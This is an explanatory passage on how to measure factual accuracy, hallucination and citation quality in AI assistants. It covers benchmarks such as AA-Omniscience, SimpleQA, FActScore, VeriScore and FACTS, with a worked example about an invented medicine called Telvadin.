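At launch in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but lower scores because they made more errors. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for an error. In practice, the model that refused most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

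Scores have since risen a great deal. On 5 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have got about 24% of the questions wrong.

| AA-Omniscience | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
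|---|---|---|
| Index | 4.8 | 43 |
| Right | 36% | 67% |
| Wrong, calculated from the two rows above | 31% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | about 73% (calculated) |

The launch figure of 48% comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the benchmark. The newer model looks worse by that measure, although it gives fewer wrong answers. It answers many more questions correctly, so it has fewer left on which to abstain, and it abstains on a smaller share of those. The comparison assumes that the questions have stayed much the same, but Artificial Analysis can update them.

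MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by abstaining whenever it doesn't know the answer, which may be nearly always, so the hallucination rate is useful only when reported with accuracy.

A model's overall rank may also be a poor guide to how well it does on one subject. At the launch, Grok 4 did best on health questions, although Claude 4.1 Opus led overall. Someone choosing a model for the medicine assistant should look at the health results first, then write questions about the medicines themselves.

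### Cleaning a benchmark

Reference answers can be wrong too. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and a judge model marked 56 of those answers wrong. The researchers read the 56 and found that 15 were right and 13 were the third person's mistakes. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers, an error rate of about 3%. One question was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify by road or by air. Another was about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, and reputable websites gave different dates.

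Errors in the reference answers matter more as models improve. Suppose 3 of 100 reference answers are wrong and a model answers 98 of the questions correctly. The grader will mark about 5 of the model's answers wrong, 3 of them because of errors in the reference answers. The test can then hardly distinguish a very good model from a slightly better one.

Haas and colleagues at Google also found many near-duplicates in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions in several steps and recorded how each step changed the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

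| Step taken by Haas and colleagues | Questions left | F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
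| Accept a range of numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Correcting the reference answers and accepting ranges raised the score by more than 4 points, though the model hadn't changed. Removing the easiest questions then reversed most of that gain, so the final score was close to the original.

The accepted ranges depend on the size of the number. Counts up to 50 usually need an exact match, which is right for something like a limit of four tablets. Medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. A margin makes sense for a city's population, but it is odd for one question that asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle and accepts anything between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157.

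The cleaning also affected some models more than others. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old, while the average across all 13 models hardly changed. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This preference would lower GPT-4o's score even if the new questions were no harder in general. It may also have contributed to the drops of about 4 points for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

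### Leaked questions and outdated answers

Anyone can download SimpleQA with its answers, so a model may have trained on them, and cleaning the questions can't fix this. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the 6,000 questions in its own benchmark and kept the rest private. It chose the 600 so that models scored about the same on them as on the full set. If a new model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. With 600 questions and a score of about 60%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so a 15-point gap would be evidence of such training, but a 2-point gap would not.

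The makers of the medicine assistant should also keep their final questions private and write new ones for each test.

A reference answer can also become wrong after someone has checked it. If the manufacturer lowers the Telvadin limit from four tablets to three, a model trained on the old leaflet will still answer "four", and a grader with the old reference answer will mark this right. SimpleQA avoids the problem by asking only about facts that shouldn't change, but medicine limits change and patients need the current ones. The pharmacists should check every reference answer against the current leaflet before each test. They can mark recently changed facts separately to see whether errors come from old training data.

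### Facts never learned and facts not recalled

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes by testing 13 models on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

Two tasks checked whether a model had stored a fact. In both, the model received the original text up to just before the answer. In one it had to continue the text, and in the other it had to answer a question about the missing fact. Reasoning was turned off so that the model couldn't work out the answer. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were right.

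Each model then answered four questions without seeing the original text. Two were in the usual direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four.

*Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a Google blog post from August (Calderon and Yona, 2026), reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. The models failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Models designed to reason recovered about 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, and 5% to 15% of the facts they had not stored.

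Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how they are defined. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If failures were independent, a model that passed each storage task for 80% of facts would pass at least one for 96%, while a model that answered each question correctly for 93% of facts would answer all four correctly for only 75%. Real failures are related, so the effect is probably smaller.

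Other results are harder to explain this way. The leading models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Reversing a question made it harder to answer in free form but no harder as multiple choice, which suggests that the models had the information but couldn't produce it.

Wikipedia is also a favourable case because developers are likely to include it in training. A model may have stored far fewer facts from the leaflets of uncommon medicines. If version B gets the Telvadin limit wrong, the tester can give it the leaflet's text up to the number and ask it to continue. If it completes the sentence correctly in most runs, more reasoning may help. If it doesn't, the assistant probably needs to be given the leaflet when it answers.

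Recall can also depend on the length of the answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions separately and as part of longer requests, and the answers often disagreed. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked directly, then get it wrong in an account of his life. A good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will be accurate when it writes several paragraphs.

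## Checking long answers claim by claim

Testers usually evaluate an assistant that writes whole paragraphs by splitting each answer into claims, looking for evidence for each one and counting the claims that the evidence supports.

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with FActScore. A language model breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a reference source supports. The researchers tested the method on biographies written by language models, using Wikipedia as the source.

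Two methods from 2024 extended the approach to other kinds of text. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) has a language model search the web for evidence on each fact. VeriScore leaves out opinions and other text that nobody can check, and keeps details such as dates and places attached to the claims they modify. Much of the later work tries to reduce the errors caused by splitting answers into claims.

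### One paragraph from start to finish

Suppose a user asks version A of the invented medicine assistant what to know about Telvadin. The answer begins:

"Telvadin is a painkiller related to ibuprofen. It's a great choice for a bad back! Each tablet contains 500 milligrams. Adults can take up to six of them in 24 hours. Take it with food, and see a doctor if the pain lasts more than five days. It went on sale in 2011 and can make a stomach ulcer bleed."

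*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method for splitting sentences into claims. A model first finds the part of each sentence that can be checked. It then rewrites that part to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with "Telvadin". Next it notes relations such as cause, comparison or negation, and finally it splits the sentence into claims without losing those relations. The model also gets the user's question and two sentences on either side, because it may need them to work out what a word like "it" refers to.

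The tester, or a program, then searches for evidence on each claim and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided.

| Invented answer | Claim after rewriting | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Telvadin is a painkiller…" | Telvadin is a painkiller. | The leaflet agrees | Supported |
| "…related to ibuprofen." | Telvadin is related to ibuprofen. | The leaflet agrees | Supported |
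| "It's a great choice for a bad back!" | None (opinion) | None needed | Dropped |
| "Each tablet contains 500 milligrams." | Each Telvadin tablet contains 500 milligrams. | The leaflet agrees | Supported |
| "Adults can take up to six of them in 24 hours." | Adults can take up to six Telvadin tablets in 24 hours. | The leaflet gives a limit of four | Contradicted |
| "Take it with food…" | People should take Telvadin with food. | The leaflet agrees | Supported |
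| "…see a doctor if the pain lasts more than five days." | People who take Telvadin should see a doctor if their pain lasts more than five days. | The leaflet gives three days, a national guideline five | Undecided |
| "It went on sale in 2011…" | Telvadin went on sale in 2011. | The search finds nothing | Undecided |
| "…can make a stomach ulcer bleed." | Telvadin can make a stomach ulcer bleed. | The leaflet agrees | Supported |

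The evidence supports five of the eight claims.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats instructions, like opinions, as impossible to check. Dropping instructions may suit an encyclopedia article, but here it would remove "Take it with food" and the advice to see a doctor, which matter more to a patient than the year Telvadin went on sale. The tester can keep instructions by rewriting them as statements about what people should do.

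### Precision and F1@K

Suppose the rest of version A's answer contains 12 claims, all supported. The whole answer then has 17 supported claims out of 20, a precision of 0.85. Version B answers the same question with only five claims, all supported, so its precision is 1. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua* that a model can raise its precision by making fewer claims.

SAFE introduced a second score that also rewards an answer for saying enough, and VeriScore adopted it. The tester chooses a number K, which is how many supported claims a full answer should contain. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

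F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Invented example, K = 32 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 17 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Precision | 0.85 | 1 |
| Recall | 17/32 = 0.53 | 5/32 = 0.16 |
| F1@32 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Version A scores far higher than version B, although A's answer gives a dangerous limit of six tablets and B's contains no errors. As with short answers, the tester should list dangerous errors separately.

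Up to K supported claims, the formula is the same as

2 × supported claims / (all claims + K)

This has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so guessing can raise it too. Adding claims with only a 14% chance of being true would still raise Version B's expected score.

### Choosing K

Choosing K means judging how long an answer should be. With K = 5, version B scores 1 and version A scores 0.92, but A is ahead when K is 6 or more. No single value suits every reader, because someone who only wants to know the maximum dose is better off with a few claims, while someone starting a long course of tablets may want 30.

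A common choice for K is the average number of claims per answer in the dataset, but this assumes that the average answer is the right length. Liu and colleagues consider the choice subjective and report only precision, so their score still favours short answers. Testers who use F1@K can also publish the precision and the number of supported claims, so that others can apply a different K.

The value also has to fit the splitting method. Wang and colleagues ran several methods on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words.

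| Average per answer, with GPT-4o mini (Wang and colleagues) | Items checked | Model calls | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 claims | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 34 claims | 45 | 34 |
| ElementCheck | 18 sentences | 26 | 21 |

A K of 32 is close to the average number of claims per answer with VeriScore, but only a third of the average with SAFE. An answer split SAFE's way could reach full recall even if most of its claims were unsupported.

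### Errors in splitting

Current models reliably split simple factual text into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, meaning the answer made the claim, whether or not it was true. Another 13 (3.2%) didn't make sense on their own, and the model had missed 3 claims.

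Fifteen answers are a small sample, and text about medicines may be harder to split because it contains more conditions and exceptions. The tester should repeat this check on the assistant's own answers.

Deciding how finely to split an answer into claims is harder. Magomere and colleagues compared several splitting methods on six sets of texts, some a sentence long and some much longer. A separate model checked the claims, and the researchers compared its verdict on each text with the human label. They scored the methods by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts.

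| Method of splitting (results from Magomere and colleagues) | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| DyDecomp, which rarely splits a text | 1.7 | 65.9% |

FActScore's method produced many overlapping claims and some trivial ones, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Trivial claims raise precision because they are nearly always true. If a program added ten of them to version A's 20 claims, precision would rise from 0.85 to 0.90 without any change in the answer.

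DyDecomp, by contrast, split answers too little, so an error can go unnoticed among true statements. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, the checker detected only 8% of the unsupported answers with DyDecomp, compared with 50% with the researchers' own method.

The size of the pieces also affects the score directly, so scores by claim and by sentence are not comparable. When Bouchard and colleagues graded the same biographies both ways, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 72% by claim but only 46% by sentence. A sentence with four right claims and one wrong one counts as wrong. The researchers also left subjective claims out of the claim score but couldn't remove them from the sentences.

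Claims were easier to grade consistently than sentences. When GPT-4o regraded samples from four models, its agreement with the original grader (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences.

### Losing the context

A claim can lose a necessary detail when a program splits a sentence too finely. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One method turns this into several claims, including "France has a population of 64.5 million". A checker may reject that claim because it finds a figure that includes the overseas departments.

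VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, so a wrong year makes the entire claim wrong. TriQua checks the sentence as a whole but scores its parts separately. The population is the core statement, and the year and the exclusion are separate qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, the sentence gets two points out of three.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 human-labeled biographies. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they used, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 9.0. TriQua also had the smallest error with each of four other models, but the improvement was always modest. Biographies may suit the method because they consist mainly of simple facts about people.

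Partial credit is risky for doses. "Adults can take at most four tablets in 12 hours" could get half a point for the right number of tablets, even though the wrong period allows twice the safe dose. For the medicine assistant, the tester should count a dose as supported only if every part of it is right.

Rewriting can introduce errors too. Liu and colleagues had two judge models check whether each claim followed from its source text and made sense by itself. VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense by themselves, but on a set of varied, abstract topics, 3% to 4% of them didn't follow from the text. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't in the text. A program that adds "for adults" to a limit the assistant gave for everyone may turn a dangerous claim into a true one.

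Short claims may be better left unsplit when the evidence is already at hand. On such claims, the same Qwen3.5 model had an F1 score of 86.2% when it checked each claim whole, 85.9% with TriQua and 83.6% with VeriScore. Splitting made the checker too strict, because rejecting one part meant rejecting the whole claim. The test didn't involve searching for evidence, where smaller claims may give better results.

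### Searching for evidence

Wang and colleagues designed ElementCheck to split a sentence only when it is complex. A model lists the pairs of things that the sentence connects, such as Telvadin and ibuprofen, and a program joins the pairs into a network. If every two things in the network are connected by three links or fewer, the model checks the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it checks each pair separately, using the full sentence as context. If it can't decide about some pairs, it writes new claims about them and searches again.

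The second search helps the model recognise many more unsupported sentences. When the researchers turned off the rule about networks and gave GPT-4o mini the first ten search results for each sentence, it recognised only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Letting it search again for the parts it was unsure about raised this to 52%, though its success on supported sentences fell from 95% to 89%. Giving it 20 results without a second search lowered its success on unsupported sentences to 11%, perhaps because the extra results contained more irrelevant text.

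A program that searches once may therefore accept most errors and report a precision that is much too high. The tester can check for this by giving the program deliberately false claims, as when testing a judge model.

Wang and colleagues also compared methods on 2,468 sentences that every method had covered, again with GPT-4o mini. ElementCheck averaged 57% accuracy across three labels (supported, contradicted and undecided), and VeriScore averaged 52%. Guessing would give 33%. When they merged "contradicted" and "undecided" into one label, both methods scored about 74%, so ElementCheck was better only at telling false claims from those without enough evidence. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may do better at both tasks.

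### When the experts are wrong

These comparisons treat human labels as correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on research reports that AI systems write after searching many papers. Such a report can contain hundreds of claims, and checking a single claim can take hours.

The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in areas where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The specialists labelled 40 important or risky claims per report. A quarter of all the items they received were hidden tests with known answers. For one in five of these tests, the researchers used a narrow claim they had confirmed. For the rest, they altered real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a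 qualifier.

The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden tests right. Four fifths of the tests contained errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have missed or mislabelled between a quarter and a half of the altered sentences.

Huang and colleagues then let experts revise the labels. When a checking program's verdict differed from a label, the program had to supply evidence, and an expert compared the program's reasons with those behind the existing label. The researchers scored the program only after the experts had settled these disputes. After four rounds with increasingly capable programs, the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests was 90.9%.

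This is good evidence that experts are better at judging between two arguments than at checking a difficult claim alone. It is weaker evidence that 90.9% of the other labels are right, because inserted errors may be easier to judge than errors the AI system made itself. The procedure could also favour the programs that help revise the labels. This may partly explain why the researchers' own checker was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE on the resulting benchmark.

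For the medicine assistant, the pharmacists should record a reason and a source with every label. If the judge model's label differs, a second pharmacist can compare the two sets of reasons.

### Omissions, order and disagreement

F1@K measures how much an answer says, but not what it leaves out. Version A would score the same if it gave the colour of the tablets instead of the warning about stomach ulcers. A 2025 method called VeriFact instead compares an answer with a list of reference facts. Pharmacists could list the six facts that any general answer about Telvadin must contain. An answer with five of them would score 5/6, and the tester would know which one was missing. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, but pharmacists can judge what patients need to know better than they can judge the right number of claims.

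True claims can also mislead, as "Telvadin contains no ibuprofen" did in the earlier example. The order of claims can strengthen the false impression, for example if the assistant first writes, "Ibuprofen can make a stomach ulcer bleed. People with ulcers often need a different painkiller." A program that checks each claim by itself can't detect this. ElementCheck keeps sentences whole, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly handles meaning that spans several sentences. A pharmacist can read the whole answer and add the claims it implies to the list.

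When good sources disagree about a claim, as the leaflet and the national guideline do about when to see a doctor, ElementCheck labels the claim undecided. It gives the same label to a claim with no evidence. Both lower precision as much as a false claim does. Version A's three unsupported claims are one false dose, one date that the search couldn't confirm and one piece of advice on which the sources differ. The tester should publish separate counts of false, unconfirmed and disputed claims.

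When sources disagree, finding one document that supports a claim doesn't settle the disagreement. Huang and colleagues warn that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the claim. The tester should therefore also search for opposing evidence, and decide in advance which source takes priority. An assistant can also report the disagreement. "The leaflet advises seeing a doctor after three days, and the national guideline after five" contains two claims, and the evidence supports both.

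## Checking sources and the existence of what is named

A program that checks claims usually looks for its own evidence, but many assistants cite sources in their answers. They also name papers, laws, products and people. The tester checks whether each named thing exists, whether it is the one the sentence is about, and whether any cited source supports the sentence. Few readers will make these checks. In a survey covered by The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of people said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources.

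Suppose version B of the invented assistant writes that each Telvadin tablet contains 250 milligrams, and cites a leaflet. The model may have made up the leaflet. The leaflet may also be real but belong to Telvadin Junior, a weaker product for children, or it may be the right leaflet but list the amount as 500 milligrams. The makers need to know which of these happened, because fixing a search that finds the wrong product is different from fixing a model that misreads the right page.

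### Looking up names

The tester starts by looking for each name in a registry.

| Named thing | Where to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | An index of publications, by title and by DOI (a permanent identifier) | The DOI is real but belongs to another paper |
| Court case | The court's records or a legal database, by case number | The number belongs to a different case |
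| Software package | The registry from which programmers install it | Someone has registered a name that models often invent, perhaps to spread malicious code |
| Web address | The address itself, then an archive of old pages | The page has moved or blocks programs, so it seems never to have existed |

A failed search for a name doesn't prove that a model invented it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Their program first searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o mini then removed entries that weren't academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched. It also corrected badly extracted titles, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. More than two thirds of the entries that the first search missed were therefore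 either findable or not academic references.

The program looked for the rest in Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if it found a matching record or several papers citing a work with the same title. This rule helps with obscure books, but it would also accept an invented paper whose citation several authors had copied from one another. A tester checking an assistant's output should ask for the work itself, or at least a catalogue entry from its publisher.

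### Finding the right referent

A name can belong to something real that is not what the output describes. If a name is ambiguous, the tester lists the candidates and compares their details with those in the output. The details to compare are the authors, year and journal for a paper, and the strength, form, manufacturer and country for a medicine, since the same brand name can belong to different medicines in different countries. If two candidates fit equally well, the tester should record the name as ambiguous instead of choosing the one that makes the sentence true.

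*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real papers cited with wrong details. It mentions an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Sixty-six of the citations were completely invented, and all 100 had several details wrong. The tester needs a rule for cases like the other 34, such as counting a reference as real if the title and at least one author match. Otherwise two graders could report very different rates of invented references for the same list.

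People's names are harder to check because many researchers share a name. When Zhao and colleagues linked cited authors to real people, they accepted a link only if the citing paper was close in subject to that person's other work. Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than others to match anyone. Those who matched had published 68.8% more papers than authors named in comparable real references, so a well-known name is no evidence that a reference is genuine.

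### How often models invent references

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models by asking them for references and looking up the results. DeepSeek did best, with 14.23% of its 27,973 citations invalid, and Hunyuan did worst, with 94.93%. Neither web search nor asking for step-by-step reasoning had a consistent effect across the models. DeepSeek's published margin of error is 1.65 percentage points, about four times what it would be if the citations were independent, presumably because citations in the same reply tend to be invalid together.

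*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found rates of fabricated citations from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Given the same prompts, the two GPT-5 models gave 3,555 and 3,293 citations, while the other eight models gave between 5,393 and 9,117 each. GPT-5 mini's rate may be lower partly because it cited less, so a tester should also count the real references each model supplied.

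Older figures are similar. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its citations and GPT-4 made up 18%. The studies used different questions, so the figures don't show whether models in general have improved.

Rates of invented references are far lower in published papers, because people chose or checked most of the references. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, misprints and gaps in the indexes caused nearly all failures to match a reference. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the rate as the increase in the share of unmatched references since then.

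| Results from Zhao and colleagues | References checked, 2020 to 2025 | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, maths and computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method gives a rate for a whole collection but can't identify which references are invented. It also depends on ordinary errors having stayed as common as before. Papers whose wording suggested more use of language models also had more unmatched references, which supports the estimate.

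Most of the affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to find invented references. If 1 of 50 references is invented, someone who checks 10 at random has a 20% chance of finding it. Journals also miss many, as Zhao and colleagues found when they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into print and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

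### Comparing each sentence with its source

Once the tester knows that a source exists and is the right one, a grader finds the relevant passage and judges whether it supports the sentence. The grader may first need to split a long sentence into separate claims. They should ignore what they already know about the subject, because a true sentence can cite a source that doesn't support it. They should also keep a copy of the page, which may change before anyone questions the result.

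Citation recall is the share of sentences whose cited sources, taken together, support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose version B gives this five-sentence answer.

| Invented answer | Sources cited | Citations that help | Sentence supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults can take up to four Telvadin tablets in 24 hours." | Telvadin leaflet | 1 of 1 | Yes |
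| "Each tablet contains 250 milligrams." | Telvadin Junior leaflet | 0 of 1 | No |
| "It works faster than ibuprofen." | A paper that nobody wrote | 0 of 1 | No |
| "People with a stomach ulcer or on blood thinners should avoid it." | Telvadin leaflet (ulcers), national guideline (blood thinners), a page on storing Telvadin | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| "Take it with food." | None | None | No |

The sources support two of the five sentences, so recall is 40%. Three of the six citations support what they are cited for, so precision is 50%. Of the other three, one cites a document that doesn't exist, one cites a document that isn't about Telvadin, and one cites a document that is about Telvadin but doesn't support the claim.

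The fourth sentence needs both the leaflet and the guideline to support it. A stricter grader might require each citation to support the whole sentence by itself, and precision would then fall to 1/6, or 17%. The tester should publish the grading rule along with the precision figure.

It is easy to raise precision in ways that lower recall, and vice versa. If version B's only citation were to the leaflet, for the first sentence, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. If it cited every document it had found for every sentence, recall would rise and precision would fall. Neither measures truth. For example, "Take it with food" is correct but lowers recall.

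### AI assistants and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international studies of how assistants answer questions about the news. It comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinions and separation of opinion from fact.

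Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall figure for sourcing problems would be about 18%.

These are shares of answers, so they can't be compared with citation precision, which is a share of citations. The sourcing rating also combines failures on the three checks with a fourth fault, giving no source at all. That fault accounts for much of Gemini's result, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made attributions such as "according to RTVE" that the journalists found wrong or impossible to verify.

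The wording of the questions may have contributed. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users don't include. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without linking to it.

Examples from the study show why the checks need to be separate:

- Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced links to pages that didn't exist. Some of these seemed to be on the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted the articles.
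- ChatGPT took a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair" and attributed it to President Zelensky. The quotation was real and the cited source named the right speaker.
- Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. One of the others was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. Some were altered and others seemed to be made up. A program can catch many of these problems by searching the cited page for the exact words.

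An earlier BBC study allows a limited comparison over time. Among answers rated by the BBC, the share with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 in the first study to 37% of 237 in the second. The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points if the answers are independent. The first study used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so better subscriptions can't explain the improvement. The journalists who rated the answers worked for organisations that want AI companies to change how they use news, and an outside check of the ratings would make the findings more convincing.

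In October 2025 the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. It was still using the same figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### The FACTS suite

Checking citations by hand is slow, so benchmarks use judge models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests from Google, including one that checks whether sources support a model's answers.

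- The memory test has 2,104 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. The model has no tools.
- The search test has 1,884 questions that usually need several searches, such as which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. Every model uses the same search engine.
- The document test supplies a text of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on that text.
- The image test has 1,522 questions about pictures. An answer must contain the essential facts on a list written by people and must not contradict the list, the picture or common knowledge.

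The overall score in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) is the average of a model's four accuracies. In the results announced in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at 68.8%.

| FACTS at its launch (%) | Overall | Memory | Search | Document | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 |
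| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs a live leaderboard, which is a better guide than the launch table for anyone choosing a model now. The launch table is still useful for showing how poorly the overall score predicts performance on one task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with documents but was 20 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on search. Claude Opus 4.5 answered few questions from memory but did well when it could search. Because the medicine assistant answers from leaflets, its makers would look at the document column first.

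In the document test, two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each read the text, the request and the whole answer. A judge fails the answer if even one claim that needs support lacks it. The judges also check whether the answer addresses the request. An answer that says only that wind energy "has some challenges too" may be fully supported, but it counts as wrong if the user asked for the main disadvantages. The score is the average across the two judges.

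Cheng and colleagues compared the model judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published rates imply that people considered 252 of the answers supported and 68 unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 210 of the 252 supported answers and rejected 33 of the 68 unsupported ones, while GPT-5 accepted 183 and rejected 46. Youden's index (1 for a perfect judge) is only about 0.32 for Gemini and 0.40 for GPT-5.

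With these error rates, a model whose answers were all supported would score about 78%, and one whose answers were all unsupported would score about 42%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 29.3%, so either the judges' error rates vary between models or many of its answers didn't address the request. Either way, a gap of a few points in the document column is weak evidence that one model is better. Both judges also come from the same families as models in the test, and models tend to rate their own outputs higher. Using judges from two companies reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

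### Kinds of support

All these methods label a sentence as either supported or unsupported. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* that using only two labels hides differences that readers need to know about. They asked four commercial systems for an invented company's revenue, which a report gave as $847.2 million. One repeated the figure exactly, another rounded it to "over $847 million", and a third treated "revenue" as meaning "total revenue". A grader would probably label all three answers "supported".

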